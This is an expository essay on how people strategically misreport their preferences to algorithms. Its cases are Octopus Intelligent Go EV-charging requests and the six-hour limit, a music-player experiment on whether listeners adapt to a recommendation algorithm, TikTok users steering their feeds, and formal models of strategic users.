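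A slow charger had a similar effect. Suppose a car needs 27.6 kWh. A 7 kW charger delivers that in four hours, all within the night window. A cable plugged into an ordinary three-pin socket, at about 2.3 kW, takes 12 hours, for example from 20:30 to 08:30, and six of those hours fall outside the night window. If the house uses 1 kWh in each of those six hours, the electricity for car and house costs £3.59 with the fast charger and £2.18 with the slow one. The driver saves £1.41 without entering anything false, so checking whether requests were honest would not have prevented it.

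Customers had noticed this by January 2024. In *Octopus Intelligent Go*, a thread on the consumer forum MoneySavingExpert, one member pointed out that a slow charger made the whole house more likely to get a longer period of cheap electricity. Another asked why anyone would then want a fast charger, and someone replied that some people need a full battery to get to work.

### Why the scheduler depends on the driver's word

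Octopus can only work out how much energy a car needs if it knows how full the battery is. If the driver has linked the car, the car's online service supplies that figure. The driver sets a target, such as 80%, and Octopus calculates the difference.

A home charger usually cannot read a car's battery level because, as drivers explained in *Intelligent Octopus Go works like a dream*, the Type 2 cable used for home charging in Britain carries only basic signals. The charger can detect that the car is full only when the car stops drawing power. Some drivers could not link their car instead, because manufacturers such as MG did not let Octopus read their cars' batteries. Drivers who link a charger therefore use the app to set how much charge to add, with options such as "+80%". To keep the setting accurate, they have to check the car and update the app at each charge.

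Octopus can discover an overstated request afterwards. If a driver asks for 84 kWh every night and the car stops charging after 17, the charger's records show a fivefold overstatement, but the request has already shaped that night's schedule. The records help much less with a false deadline, because a car that stays on the drive until nine may still have needed to be ready at seven.

### Drivers who left "add 100%" set

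In the MG forum thread *Intelligent Octopus Go works like a dream*, a driver thinking of joining the tariff asked whether they had to enter an amount at every charge or could set a fixed percentage and leave it. One member replied, "Just leave it set at 100%, it will work fine." Another called this advice "tariff gaming", and the dispute ran for pages.

Drivers who left a high charge target set gave different reasons. One kept it at +80% because that was always enough and the app did not ask again each night. The same driver left the ready-by time at 05:30 because they swam at 06:15 three days a week and saw no need to change it for the other four. Both entries were false on many nights, but the driver seems to have wanted convenience and a margin of safety rather than extra cheap slots.

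The driver who had given the original advice made more use of the slots. When the charger came on during peak hours, an automated system started charging the home batteries too. Heat pumps, a washing machine and a tumble dryer also ran at these times. The driver reported an average price of 7.1p to 7.8p per kWh over the whole supply. That is very low, but legitimate overnight charging of the batteries could explain much of it. The driver later said that the 100% setting did not usually start early charging, and that they lowered it when it did.

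One MoneySavingExpert member wondered whether a ready-by time of 9 am, on days when the car was staying at home, would move the cheap slots to hours when the household was awake. Another tested an earlier deadline and found that changing the time from 7 am to 4 am added a slot from 23:00 to 23:30, and that changing it back after 23:30 removed the slot. This member stopped the car from charging during that slot and said they had not run anything extra to take advantage of it.

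Users who want cheap evening electricity enter a departure time earlier than their real one, and users who want cheap morning electricity enter a later one. Anyone learning departure times from these entries could not correct both errors by subtracting a fixed safety margin from every request.

The objectors' main complaint was that a car charging at full power from 16:30 to 19:00 adds to demand at the worst time of day for the grid, which the tariff was meant to prevent. They also feared that Octopus would respond by making the tariff worse for everyone. Defenders replied that Octopus supplied many thousands of homes and could measure how much people overstated on average and allow for it.

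That reply works for forecasting total demand, but not for scheduling one car. If drivers on average took 40% of what they requested and Octopus planned for only 40% of each request, an honest driver would wake up to a car well short of its target. Honest drivers would then have a reason to inflate their requests too.

The forum posts show that some people left inflated requests in place and that other customers objected, but they don't reliably show how many people left them. In *Intelligent Octopus Go works like a dream*, the administrator of a Facebook group with 6,500 members estimated that over 95% understood that they should adjust the amount. That was an impression from a group devoted to one brand of charger, and another driver objected that such enthusiasts were not typical of the public. The administrator also distinguished deliberate gaming from leaving the setting alone because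 nobody had explained it, though both produce the same log entries.

### What the rules required

Under the 2023 terms, customers "must record" their operating preferences, such as the time they need the car and how much energy they "would like to add". The terms do not expressly ban asking for more than the car needs. One objector on the MG forum argued that "must" made an inflated request a breach of contract. But a driver who doesn't know how far they will go tomorrow might truthfully say that they would like a full battery.

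The driver who had recommended the 100% setting said that Octopus got in touch after another member passed on the posts, and that staff confirmed there was nothing of concern on the account. The driver still conceded the argument and advised others to "pay more attention to the % requested", but in a later post complained that Octopus had mentioned "unusual charging practices" and refused to say what they were.

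Forum members also reported that myenergi, which makes the zappi charger, had warned customers in its 2024 guidance not to game the tariff. The current guidance, *zappi & Intelligent Octopus Go*, has no such warning. It tells drivers to set their charging request and ready-by time in the Octopus controls, and refers questions about charging slots and bills to Octopus.

### Six hours for the car

The 2023 terms already set a fair-use limit of six hours of managed charging in any 24 hours. Octopus reserved the right to bill anything beyond that at the day rate, but customers on the forum said it did not do so. The company later emailed customers that it would start applying the limit automatically by the end of January 2026, according to a copy posted by forum member EVsince2016. A further notice, which a customer quoted in *Octopus Go Intelligent new 6 hours charging limit*, moved the expected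 date to March. In May, Octopus was still describing the changes as "rolling out soon", and the December sales page lists the six-hour limit as part of the tariff.

The new rules separate the car's bill from the house's. Octopus knows when the car started and stopped charging, so it can work out the car's share of the smart-meter reading. Octopus Energy's *Intelligent Octopus Go*, an explanation that the company published on 7 May 2026, sets out how the rates apply:

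- The house still gets the off-peak rate from 23:30 to 05:30.
- The car gets up to six hours of off-peak charging between one midday and the next, at whatever times Octopus chooses.
- If Octopus charges the car outside the night window and within those six hours, the house gets the off-peak rate for that half hour too.
- Any further charging costs the day rate, even at two in the morning when the house is on the cheap rate.

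Octopus has also introduced a switch called Charge Cap, which stops the car before it reaches the expensive hours.

To explain why it was enforcing the limit, Octopus told customers in the email that about 80% of charging sessions already took less than six hours, and that scheduling more raised its costs because it had to charge cars when wholesale prices and stress on the grid were higher. In May it said it wanted to keep the tariff "competitive, simple, and fair". It did not mention gaming in either explanation. Some forum members had predicted since 2024 that gaming would lead to a change, citing posts by myenergi staff and an unnamed partner of Octopus. That evidence is second-hand and dates from long before Octopus enforced the limit, so it does not establish why the company acted. The 80% figure does not show how often people overstated their needs, because it measures how long cars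 charged, not what drivers requested.

The limit changes the incentives. In the slow-charger example, charging the car now costs 90p for the first six of the 12 hours and £4.14 for the other six. The house gets the cheap rate from 20:30 to 23:30 but pays the day rate from 05:30 to 08:30, which adds £1.10. The total rises from £2.18 to about £6.13, while the household with the fast charger still pays £3.59. With Charge Cap on, the slow charger would stop after six hours and deliver only half the energy. Ohme, another charger maker, warns customers that a slow-charging car may get less energy within the discounted period.

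The effect on inflated requests is weaker. Octopus counts only the time that the car actually charges, so a driver who asks for 100% and takes 20% uses two and a half of the six hours. If the request still causes charging to start at 16:30, the house gets cheap electricity until 19:00 and saves the same 94p. The driver probably loses the larger saving of £2.35, because Octopus says that the house does not get the lower rate for a planned half hour if the driver unplugs before it starts, and it is unlikely to treat a full car more generously. Charge Cap may remove the 94p as well, because Octopus described it as limiting charging to the six cheapest hours, which seldom include the early evening.

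The limit may also give people a reason to ask for too little charge. Octopus notifies BMW, Mini and Polestar drivers if their settings will take them past six hours, and suggests a lower target. Accepting it is sensible and deceives no one, but the new target reflects what the driver is willing to pay as well as how far they expect to drive. A naive learner would infer that they need less charge.

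### Reading, predicting or paying

The simplest way to avoid relying on the driver's word is to read the battery level directly from the car. Octopus says it prefers customers to link the car because the real battery level helps it produce a better schedule. Drivers can still ask for more than they need by setting a target of 100%, but the car will then take that energy and they will pay for it. The next day, Octopus can see that the battery is nearly full and plan a short top-up, so the same setting cannot produce a 13-hour schedule every night. However, the battery level can't be used to check the departure time. Linking the car can also be unsuitable for households with two electric cars and one charger, or where the car maker's connection is less reliable than the charger's.

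Instead of relying on what the driver enters, a scheduler could estimate the energy needed from how much the car took on previous nights, and the departure time from when the driver usually unplugs. Such estimates can be more accurate than what drivers enter even when no one is gaming the system, as Lee and colleagues found with workplace drivers.

How well prediction discourages distortion depends on how the scheduler uses it. Recommended settings of the kind Kreft and colleagues proposed should work well for people who leave +80% in place to save trouble, because the setting that takes no effort would then be accurate. They would do little to stop people who want the extra slots, who could still type in a higher figure. If the scheduler instead acted directly on its predictions, drivers would gain nothing by entering false settings. But a driver with an early flight could then find the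 car half charged, and anyone determined to mislead the system could still fake an early departure by unplugging the car at five. That should put most people off, because it takes more effort than changing a number on a screen.

A third option is to pay drivers for being flexible. Marxen and colleagues (2023) examined ways to encourage flexibility in *Empirical evaluation of behavioral interventions to enhance flexibility provision in smart charging*, and payment is the most direct. Suppose a supplier paid 10p for each hour a driver added to the ready-by time. Drivers usually exaggerate their urgency, but someone who leaves at nine would now lose 20p by entering seven. Someone who leaves at seven could earn 20p by entering nine, but would risk finding the car uncharged or having to pay the day rate for a bump charge. Drivers would still be tempted to misreport, but they would bear the risk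 themselves. The payment would work less well for drivers whose batteries were nearly full, because they could claim to be flexible at no risk while offering the grid very little.

Octopus already offers a mild reward of this kind. The Streams feature in its app counts how many days in a row a customer has charged, to encourage people to keep their cars plugged in. Customers could plug in just to maintain the streak, but Octopus has little reason to object because it wants as many cars connected as possible.

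*Doing the Laundry with Agents* (Costanza, Fischer and colleagues, 2014) describes an earlier British trial that asked ten households for similar information about laundry. They could book washing-machine slots under electricity prices that changed through the day, and a software agent used each booking to charge a battery in advance, when electricity was cheap. The main findings were about the tension between a system that relied on people planning ahead and the way households organise their washing, not about false bookings. This is a weak null result, because the trial lasted only a month and was not designed to look for false bookings. Households also had little apparent reason to book washes they didn't mean to run, since doing so would not have made the rest of their electricity any cheaper.

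## An experiment on whether listeners adapt to a music algorithm

Most of the evidence from thermostats and car chargers comes from people describing their own habits. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen and colleagues instead changed what people believed about a music player and recorded how they used it. *Recommending to Strategic Users* (Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, 2023) had already documented strategic viewing in a large online survey, but Cen and colleagues knew of no earlier experiment that had tested for such behaviour by observing what people did.

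### Naive and strategic users

The experiment tests the naive learner's assumption that people react to a song or video the same way no matter which algorithm picked it. In their 2023 paper, Cen and colleagues call this an exogeneity assumption.

The 2024 paper sets out two kinds of user. U(z, b) is the payoff a user gets from item z by responding with behaviour b, such as skipping a video or watching it and pressing "like". A naive user looks at each item separately and picks the b with the highest U(z, b). A strategic user picks a policy, meaning a rule for responding to any item, that maximises the expected total over T items:

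E[U(z₁, b₁) + U(z₂, b₂) + … + U(z_T, b_T)]

The expectation, E, depends on the user's belief about how the algorithm turns past behaviour into the next recommendation. That belief may be wrong. If T is 1, there are no later items to influence, so both users behave the same way.

Cen and colleagues give the example of someone who would enjoy a cat video but prefers most other videos. To illustrate with invented payoffs, suppose this viewer will see ten videos, the first about cats. Watching a cat video is worth 1, skipping it is worth 0, and other videos are worth 2 each. Pressing "like" adds no enjoyment. The viewer believes that after any sign of interest in the first video, the other nine will all be about cats.

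| Response to the first video | Payoff now | Total if watching counts as interest | Total if only likes count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch and like | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Watch without liking | 1 | 10 | 19 |
| Skip | 0 | 18 | 18 |

A naive user considers only the immediate payoff and watches the cat video. A strategic user who thinks the app tracks watching will skip it, while one who thinks the app tracks only likes will watch it without pressing the like button. All three users have the same tastes, but a naive learner would conclude that the one who skipped the video does not enjoy cat videos.

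Skipping can be the better choice even if the viewer is not certain about the algorithm. If watching leads to nine cat videos with probability p, and to the usual mix otherwise, it is worth 19 − 9p in total. Skipping is worth 18, so it is better whenever p is more than one in nine. A vague suspicion can be enough, because the viewer gives up so little by skipping one video.

The model assigns a payoff to each item separately, so the tenth cat video is worth as much as the first. It therefore leaves out boredom with repetition, which some participants later gave as a reason for hiding what they liked.

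Cen and colleagues varied what listeners believed about the algorithm and how many recommendations were still to come. Neither would change how a naive user behaves.

### The music player

The researchers recruited 750 people from Connect, an online research panel. Recruitment took a few hours, according to CloudResearch's *How Users Strategize to Influence Recommendation Algorithms*. The researchers excluded 28 people who had technical problems, 50 who failed attention checks and 15 whose behaviour was extremely far from the average. Of the 657 who remained, 70% used Spotify or a similar service at least a few times a week.

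Each participant used a music player built for the experiment in two five-minute sessions. They could like, dislike, skip or restart a song, or jump ahead within it. The player chose songs at random from 196 popular tracks in 16 genres, regardless of what participants did. On a real service, someone who presses "like" a lot soon hears different songs, which makes it hard to tell whether a later change in behaviour comes from the songs or from the listener's plans.

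Before the first session, Cen and colleagues told half the participants that the experiment was a test of a music-discovery algorithm, which would learn each person's tastes and recommend songs at the end. They told the other half that the aim was to learn what music the general population likes, and promised them no recommendations. In the model, the promise increases T, because it gives people later songs to care about.

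The first session was a warm-up in which everyone was asked to use the player as they would use Spotify or Pandora. Before the second session, each participant saw one of three messages, chosen at random:

- The neutral message repeated the warm-up instructions.
- The likes message explained that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes.
- The listening-time message explained that it would now give more weight to how long they spent on each song.

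Cen and colleagues registered their main outcomes in advance. They counted the songs each person rated (liked or disliked), the "fast skips" (skips within a song's first five seconds), and the clicks on the player's other controls, such as pause. They also measured the average time people spent on a song and how much that time varied from song to song.

### What listeners did differently

People who saw the likes message rated 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for people who saw the listening-time message. The table shows each message's effect relative to the neutral one, adjusted for behaviour in the warm-up, and the promise's effect relative to no promise.

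| | Likes message | Listening-time message | Promise of recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Songs rated | 2.9 more | 3.0 fewer | 3.6 more |
| Fast skips | no clear effect | no clear effect | 3.0 more |
| Clicks on other controls | no clear effect | no clear effect | 6.9 more |
| Average time per song | no clear effect | no clear effect | about a fifth shorter |
| Variation in time per song | perhaps lower (p = 0.06) | perhaps higher (p = 0.06) | about a quarter lower |

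Cen and colleagues expected people who thought listening time mattered to stay longer on songs they wanted more of and leave the others quickly. That would increase the variation in time per song without necessarily changing the average. The results are in the expected direction, but they narrowly miss the usual threshold for statistical significance after correction for the number of comparisons.

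The fall in ratings after the listening-time message is more informative than the rise after the likes message, because the listening-time message did not mention ratings. People who saw the neutral message, and so behaved as they would on Spotify, rated about three more songs than people who saw the listening-time message. Presumably, participants arrived believing that ratings matter on such services, and the listening-time message weakened that belief.

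The messages also changed how many people rated at most one song. The share was 4% for the likes message, 15% for the neutral message and 23% for the listening-time message. The promise mostly affected people who were already active. It raised the share who rated more than 20 songs from 6% to 17%, but the share who rated at most one stayed at about 15%. So a service could not make ratings collected under two algorithms comparable by multiplying everyone's count by the same factor.

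The effect of the promise is harder to interpret. People who move through songs faster hear more of them in five minutes, so they can rate more. When Cen and colleagues looked at ratings per song heard, the estimated effect of the promise was no larger than its standard error, while the effects of the two messages remained. They interpret the fast skipping as strategic, because people were giving up immediate enjoyment to give the algorithm more feedback. That may be right, but the promise came with a different description of the study. Someone who thinks they are helping to measure the general public's taste might listen to each song longer than someone who thinks they are testing a music-discovery tool, even if neither is thinking about later recommendations.

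### Age and experience

Cen and colleagues planned to separately analyze people under 25 and TikTok users, whom they expected to be more strategic. But only 72 participants were under 25, and the researchers accidentally left the TikTok question out of the final survey, so they instead divided participants at age 35 and by how often they used music services.

Both age groups rated more songs after the likes message and fewer after the listening-time message. Younger people made 5.6 more fast skips when they expected recommendations, while older people made 1.3 more (p = 0.03 for the difference). Older people seemed to respond to that expectation more through ratings and the other controls, but those differences could be due to chance.

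The promise led people who used music services more than once a week to rate 4.7 more songs, and less frequent users to rate 1.5 more. The frequent users also had larger increases in fast skips and other clicks, though these differences were less certain. This fits the strategic model, because people who listen often should have more to gain from good recommendations. But there were only about 200 infrequent users, and with so many comparisons, a few differences this large could easily arise by chance.

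### What participants said about their own behaviour

After the sessions, 53% of participants said that they had "probably" or "definitely" changed how they interacted with songs. The regression results imply about 64% among people who saw the likes message, 57% among those who saw the listening-time message and 40% among those who saw the neutral one. The 40% figure is high for people who received no new information between the sessions. Cen and colleagues suggest that some of them were getting used to the player, so most of the 53% cannot be attributed to the messages.

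Self-reports also missed real changes. Among people who did not report changing their behaviour, the likes message still led them to rate about two more songs, and the listening-time message led them to rate about three fewer. Either they adapted without noticing or they did not think of it as a change. Interviews like those with the Nest owners could miss the same kind of adaptation.

Cen and colleagues also asked participants whether they ever try to "talk" to their algorithm or "hide" things from it on the services they normally use. They estimate that 47% described clearly strategic behaviour, 28% did not and 25% gave unclear answers. These figures are rough. The question included two examples, giving a song a thumbs-up to get similar ones and avoiding an advert to prevent more like it. ChatGPT classified the answers in ten separate sessions, and the share it counted as strategic varied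 widely (standard deviation 19 percentage points).

In their answers, people described specific tactics. One person sometimes didn't give a thumbs-up to a song they liked, because they might like only one type of song by that artist. Another clicked "dislike" on YouTube videos they enjoyed and "like" on ones they didn't, in order to be "purposefully unpredictable", and used subscriptions to find what they wanted to watch. In an example of staged behaviour, someone else left a playlist from one genre running for a day or two to get more music like it.

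Other participants kept some of their activity out of the record. One had several YouTube accounts so that opening a friend's link would not affect recommendations on their main account. Others looked things up in an incognito window, where they were not signed in, to avoid changing their recorded preferences. Like the boost button in the British heating trial, these methods omit information about someone's tastes without adding anything false.

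Hannah Li, a co-author of the study, suggested in an article from Columbia Business School that recommendation systems may rely too heavily on users' known tastes, and that users should be able to alter the algorithm more easily instead of changing their behaviour. The answers about hiding liked songs fit this explanation, but the experiment could not test it because everyone heard random songs and nobody could adjust the algorithm directly.

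### Were participants trying to please the researchers?

People in experiments sometimes do what they think the researchers want, which psychologists call a demand effect. The likes message could cause one, since people who hear that likes matter may press "like" more just to be cooperative. Cen and colleagues argue that a demand effect cannot be the main explanation.

The researchers point first to the promise of recommendations. It gave no hint about which behaviours mattered, and each participant saw only one description of the study, so it would have been hard to guess what the researchers were comparing. People who received the promise still rated, skipped and clicked more, which is good evidence that they were not following a specific hint. But they might have given more feedback simply to be helpful, because they had heard that an algorithm was learning their tastes.

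Cen and colleagues also note that people changed behaviours the instructions never mentioned. For example, ratings fell after the message about listening time. This is harder to explain as simple obedience, but anyone told that listening time now counts for more can work out that ratings count for less, whether they want better recommendations or want to help the researchers. Cen and colleagues also cite the change in the variation of listening time as statistically significant, although in their own analysis it falls just short of significance after correction.

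Their remaining argument is that younger and older people responded differently to the promise, even though nothing in the instructions depended on age. But people of different ages may have different ideas of how to be helpful, and the only clear age difference was in fast skips.

A better test is whether the promise of recommendations made the messages more effective. People have more to gain from adapting to the algorithm when they expect recommendations from it, so strategic users should respond more to the messages when they have been promised some. People who want to please the researchers should respond either way. Cen and colleagues found no reliable difference, as the messages changed the number of ratings by about the same proportion with and without the promise.

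That result is weak evidence against the strategic explanation. The margin of error for the difference was about as large as the effect of the messages, so the study could have missed a substantial difference. Cen and colleagues call the result surprising. They suggest that people generally believe ratings influence algorithms more than listening time does, and so gave more ratings when promised recommendations. This could explain why the promise raised ratings under all three messages, but not why people with no promise also responded to the messages.

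Habit might explain that. Someone who has spent years training Spotify may adjust to any player's learning rule without considering what they stand to gain this time. Cen and colleagues also mention habit, as a reason their experiment might understate the effect of the promise. If habit is the explanation, people do steer algorithms in daily life, but the experiment did not capture the forward planning the model describes.

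The messages changed only what people had heard about the algorithm, but their ratings changed a great deal. This is strong evidence against the assumption that people behave the same way whatever the algorithm. The evidence that they changed their ratings to get better recommendations is weaker.

### Clearer signals or false ones

The experiment does not show that anyone misled the algorithm, because Cen and colleagues did not measure what participants really thought of the songs. Suppose a listener enjoys four of ten songs. After the likes message, they press "like" on all four. After the listening-time message, they press "like" on one and let the other three play for longer. Both sets of responses are honest, but an algorithm that counts likes would learn the listener's tastes more accurately from the first. A listener who pressed "like" on all ten songs to get more recommendations would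 also raise the average number of likes, but would make what the algorithm learns less accurate.

The main outcome adds likes and dislikes together, so it cannot distinguish between these cases. It shows that people expressed more opinions, but not whether those opinions became more favourable or less accurate. Much of the change could come from people honestly teaching the algorithm their tastes.

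Some participants did give false ratings. One hated a Blink-182 song but gave it a thumbs-up because they loved the band and punk in general. As they put it, "Sometimes you gotta play along with the algorithm". The rating misrepresents their opinion of the song, but it correctly indicates that they want similar music. A service will probably do well if it uses the rating to choose the next artist, but it will get it wrong if it uses the rating to decide whether to play that song again.

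Even honest changes in users' behaviour can mislead a company that assumes the algorithm has no effect on what users do. If the company took a missing like as indifference, it would conclude from this experiment that people who saw the listening-time message cared less about the music, although everyone heard songs from the same bank. Cen and colleagues describe a similar danger when a service tests a new algorithm and sees more likes. The service would usually conclude that users prefer the new recommendations, even though they may like them less and be pressing the button more often to push the algorithm towards something else.

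A follow-up could ask participants after the sessions for their private opinion of each song and guarantee that the answers would not affect any recommendations. If the likes message brought people's ratings closer to their private opinions, they were communicating more clearly, and if it moved the ratings further away, they were distorting. People used to managing algorithms might not believe the guarantee, so it would be safer to let them choose a few of the songs to keep. Cen and colleagues suggest studying whether strategic behaviour leaves users better off.

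They also recommend experiments on real platforms, where people have to work out the algorithm for themselves. Users' beliefs would vary more, and some would be wrong, which could weaken the average effect or make it harder to detect. On the other hand, a listener who has kept the same account for years has far more to gain from good recommendations than someone using an unfamiliar player for ten minutes. Cen and colleagues expect strategic behaviour to be more common on services like TikTok, whose users are more aware of the algorithm.

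No replication seems to have been published yet. The CV of Hannah Li (2026), updated in January, lists the paper as a working paper under minor revision at *Management Science*. In the abstract for a talk in October 2025, Cen and colleagues state that people who expected recommendations gave explicit feedback "6.9 times more", but in the paper, 6.9 is the average number of extra clicks on controls such as pause, excluding likes and dislikes.

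## Viewers who choose what to watch in order to shape their feed

Some TikTok users watch entire videos for their effect on the algorithm, though this takes longer than pressing "like". One told Haupt and colleagues that they were "careful to watch completely videos that fall under the correct category", even ones that did not interest them. Another pressed "like" on animal videos and comedy when their feed got too dark, and said they sometimes pressed it on things they did not enjoy just to see more of that type. The music-player experiment could not identify false signals like these.

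### What TikTok users reported

Haupt and colleagues ran their survey on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, in December 2022 and January 2023. They analysed 100 complete responses, all from the United States, though they call the survey large-scale. Most respondents were aged 30 to 59, older than the typical TikTok user, and over 70% had used the app for more than a year.

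About 60% of respondents described doing something to influence their future feed. Some 21% made sure to watch what they wanted to see more of, and 17% used likes, follows or buttons such as "Not interested". The 60% may be too high, because the survey asked "Which actions do you take to curate the content", which assumes that people take some. However, *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* asked a more neutral question and found a similar figure. It surveyed 100 American users of social media, streaming and music services in May 2025. Sixty-eight said they had intentionally interacted with something to affect their own recommendations, and 62 said they had intentionally avoided something.

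Much of the time, these viewers are probably signaling their real tastes, for example by watching more cooking videos to get more of them. Haupt and colleagues mention respondents who watched things they disliked, but do not report how many.

The researchers asked what respondents would do differently in a private mode, where TikTok did not record what they watched. The answers give a better idea of how many people withhold signals. Ten would watch more of what they normally avoided being associated with, nine would watch things they did not want clogging their feed, and nine would explore new topics. Another 59 would change nothing, including 14 who did not want to lose their personalised recommendations. So perhaps one respondent in ten was avoiding videos specifically to protect their feed.

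The survey also asked people to choose a video that would steer the feed towards a goal. To get more sport, most chose a beard-cutting tutorial over a makeup tutorial or a song performed in a historic venue. To get less makeup, most chose an American football breakdown or a weightlifting competition. More than half explained their choices in terms of gender. The questions were hypothetical and had three options each, but the answers suggest that people use gender stereotypes to steer their feeds. A woman who wants fewer makeup videos, for example, might watch weightlifting even if it doesn't interest her.

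Some methods may not work at all. One respondent deliberately talked about topics in front of their phone so that those topics would appear in their feed, but the phone's microphone may not have been recording.

Earlier interview studies had described similar efforts. Haupt and colleagues cite Simpson and colleagues (2022), who studied whether LGBTQ+ users could get TikTok to reflect particular parts of their identity. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* summarises the findings of Karizat and colleagues (2021), who reported that some TikTok users believed the algorithm suppressed marginalised people's videos. Activists among them deliberately engaged with those videos so that other people would see them.

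### Why viewers with unusual tastes exaggerate

Haupt and colleagues modelled these accounts as a game. The platform first commits to a rule that converts a viewing record into a recommendation. Users know the rule and decide how much of each kind of content to watch during a trial phase, which the paper calls the cold start. The platform then applies the rule and serves each user only one kind of content. Users gain 1 from watching a video they like and lose 1 from watching a video they dislike. The platform has the same goal as its users, so any distortion comes from the difficulty of recognising their tastes, not from a conflict of interest.

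The numbers below are invented because the paper's worked example contains an error that makes its "minority" more than half of all users. Suppose a quarter of users are birdwatchers and the rest are football fans. The trial includes three birdwatching videos. A birdwatcher has a 60% chance of enjoying each one, and a football fan has a 10% chance. If everyone watches only what they enjoy, a person who watches two of the three has an 84% chance of being a birdwatcher, while a person who watches one has a 28% chance. The platform therefore gives the birdwatching feed to anyone who watches at least two.

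Suppose also that getting the right feed is worth 5, and that a birdwatcher can either watch honestly or watch all three videos regardless.

| | Watches honestly | Watches all three |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff during the trial | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Chance of the right feed if the rule is two videos | 65% | 100% |
| Total under that rule | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| Chance of the right feed if the rule is three videos | 22% | 100% |
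| Total under that rule | 2.9 | 5.6 |

Each birdwatcher does better by watching all three. But once they all do, only football fans stop at two. A naive platform will then require three and infer that birdwatchers enjoy every birdwatching video, when they dislike 40% of them.

The birdwatchers bear the loss. Those who exaggerate give up 1.2 during the trial, and those who watch honestly fall from 5.0 to 2.9 because the others exaggerate. Football fans have little reason to distort what they watch, since under the original rule the platform mistakes only 3% of them for birdwatchers. Haupt and colleagues prove that, with two types of user, a member of the exaggerating group would do at least as well if the rest of the group watched honestly. Exaggeration does have a benefit in this example, because it lets the platform recognise every birdwatcher, but they have to watch bad videos to be recognised.

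Viewers may also skip videos they like. Suppose birdwatchers and football fans enjoy comedy equally, and a birdwatcher is shown no birdwatching videos during the trial. Skipping the comedies may be the birdwatcher's only way to look different from a football fan. If enough birdwatchers do this, watching comedy becomes evidence of being a football fan, which gives the remaining birdwatchers a reason to skip it too.

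### What the platform could do about it

Haupt and colleagues examine three changes that a platform could make without knowing everyone's true tastes.

The platform could act as though the minority were larger than the data suggest, so that it needs less evidence to identify a member. If the platform in the example treated half its users as birdwatchers, it would give the birdwatching feed to anyone who chose one birdwatching video. An honest birdwatcher would then get the right feed 94% of the time, for a total of 6.5, and would have no reason to exaggerate. However, 27% of football fans would get the wrong feed. Football fans would then have a reason to distort their choices by skipping the occasional birdwatching video they would have enjoyed.

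The platform could also promise to ignore certain content, which the paper calls an automatic incognito mode. If watching comedy had no effect on recommendations, birdwatchers could enjoy it freely. But the platform would find it harder to identify birdwatchers who had seen no birdwatching videos. The promise also has to be credible, since people who do not believe it will keep skipping.

Finally, the platform could choose better trial videos. The ideal ones are enjoyable and help the platform tell groups of viewers apart, but videos that everyone enjoys are little help in doing that.

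Haupt and colleagues also argue that platforms can take likes, follows and "see less" buttons at face value, because using them does not require giving up anything enjoyable to watch. That seems too optimistic, because buttons make it easier to exaggerate preferences as well as to report them honestly. In the music-player experiment, people changed how many songs they rated according to what they had heard about the algorithm, and the TikTok user who liked videos to see more of that type was giving false explicit feedback.

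The model also simplifies how feeds work. Its users know the platform's rule, while real users rely on theories about it that may be wrong. The platform in the model stops learning after the trial.

### When the platform changes its algorithm

A viewer's steering can improve a platform's recommendations for years and then mislead the platform when the platform changes something. Cen and colleagues (2023) illustrate this with a service that sorts viewers into horror fans, comedy fans and people who like both.

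Suppose the service has ten horror films and ten comedies, and one viewer likes eight of the horror films and four of the comedies. If she clicks on everything she likes, the service infers that she likes both genres and splits her feed evenly between them, so she likes 60% of what she sees. If she ignores the comedies, the service shows her only horror and she likes 80%. The service also benefits, because it earns money from clicks and she now clicks more often.

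Suppose the service now considers removing violent and crude films, which would eliminate the eight horror films she likes and the six comedies she dislikes. According to her record, she would have nothing left to click on. In reality, she would switch to clicking on comedies, and she would like all four that remained. The service might abandon a change that would have pleased her because it assumed that her strategic clicks showed what she likes.

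Cen and colleagues prove more generally that when users are strategic, even a platform that can represent almost any pattern of behaviour can be nearly as wrong as possible about the effects of a tiny change to its algorithm. This is because a small change can make a completely different strategy best for the user. If users are naive, a platform with a detailed enough model can predict the effects of a well-behaved change to any desired accuracy. The result for strategic users is a worst case, and typical errors may be much smaller.

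A more detailed model of users can even make things worse. The horror fan relies on the service misinterpreting her clicks in a way that gives her a feed she likes. If the service adds a category that fits her selective clicking more closely but comes with a feed she dislikes, she has to distort her behaviour further or settle for worse recommendations, and either could reduce the number of clicks.

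A strategyproof algorithm can still serve its users badly. Cen and colleagues give the example of a service that recommends only videos everyone hates, which is strategyproof because nobody can gain by misleading it. They propose a standard of trustworthiness that also requires the service to work reasonably well for honest users. Platforms could move towards this standard by letting people choose between several feeds. Someone who wants serious documentaries on some evenings and junk on others could then pick the feed that suits their mood, without having to avoid junk for fear of losing the documentaries. Platforms could also give people a way to tell them what is wrong.

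### How far ahead a viewer must plan

Viewers' own habits can also make a feed hard to steer. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models a person who chooses deliberately whether to start on something but then continues on impulse, and a platform that tries to maximise the time people spend.

One of his examples is a listener who wants calm music while she works but is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her. She listens for longer when those songs play, so the platform tends to play them. To change that, she has to reject songs she would partly enjoy.

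Let calm music be worth r_b to her each round and the singer r_a, where r_b is larger. She values the next round at a fraction γ of the current one. If she always accepts the singer, her total is r_a ÷ (1 − γ). If she refuses once and gets calm music from then on, her total is γ × r_b ÷ (1 − γ). Refusing is better when γ × r_b is greater than r_a. Shirali expresses this as a planning horizon, H = 1 ÷ (1 − γ), which is roughly the number of rounds she takes into account:

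H > r_b ÷ (r_b − r_a)

If calm music is worth 10 and the singer 8, she must look more than five rounds ahead, or more than 20 if the singer is worth 9.5. A listener with a shorter horizon accepts the singer every time, and her behaviour serves the platform's goal. The condition applies when other users' habits make the singer the platform's default choice. If enough similar listeners want calm music, the platform will provide it without such a sacrifice.

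Shirali then adds a small button that gives the user no direct benefit and costs a little effort to press. The listener can now communicate her preference without refusing every song. Suppose pressing it costs 1, and the singer holds her attention twice as long as calm music does. She can accept the singer just under half the time and press the button, which gives her about 8 ÷ 2 − 1 = 3 in the first round instead of nothing. The required horizon falls from 5 to 3.5. In general it is

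H > (r_b − (k × r_a − c)) ÷ (r_b − r_a)

where c is the cost of pressing the button and k is the time she spends on calm music divided by the time she spends on the singer, here one half.

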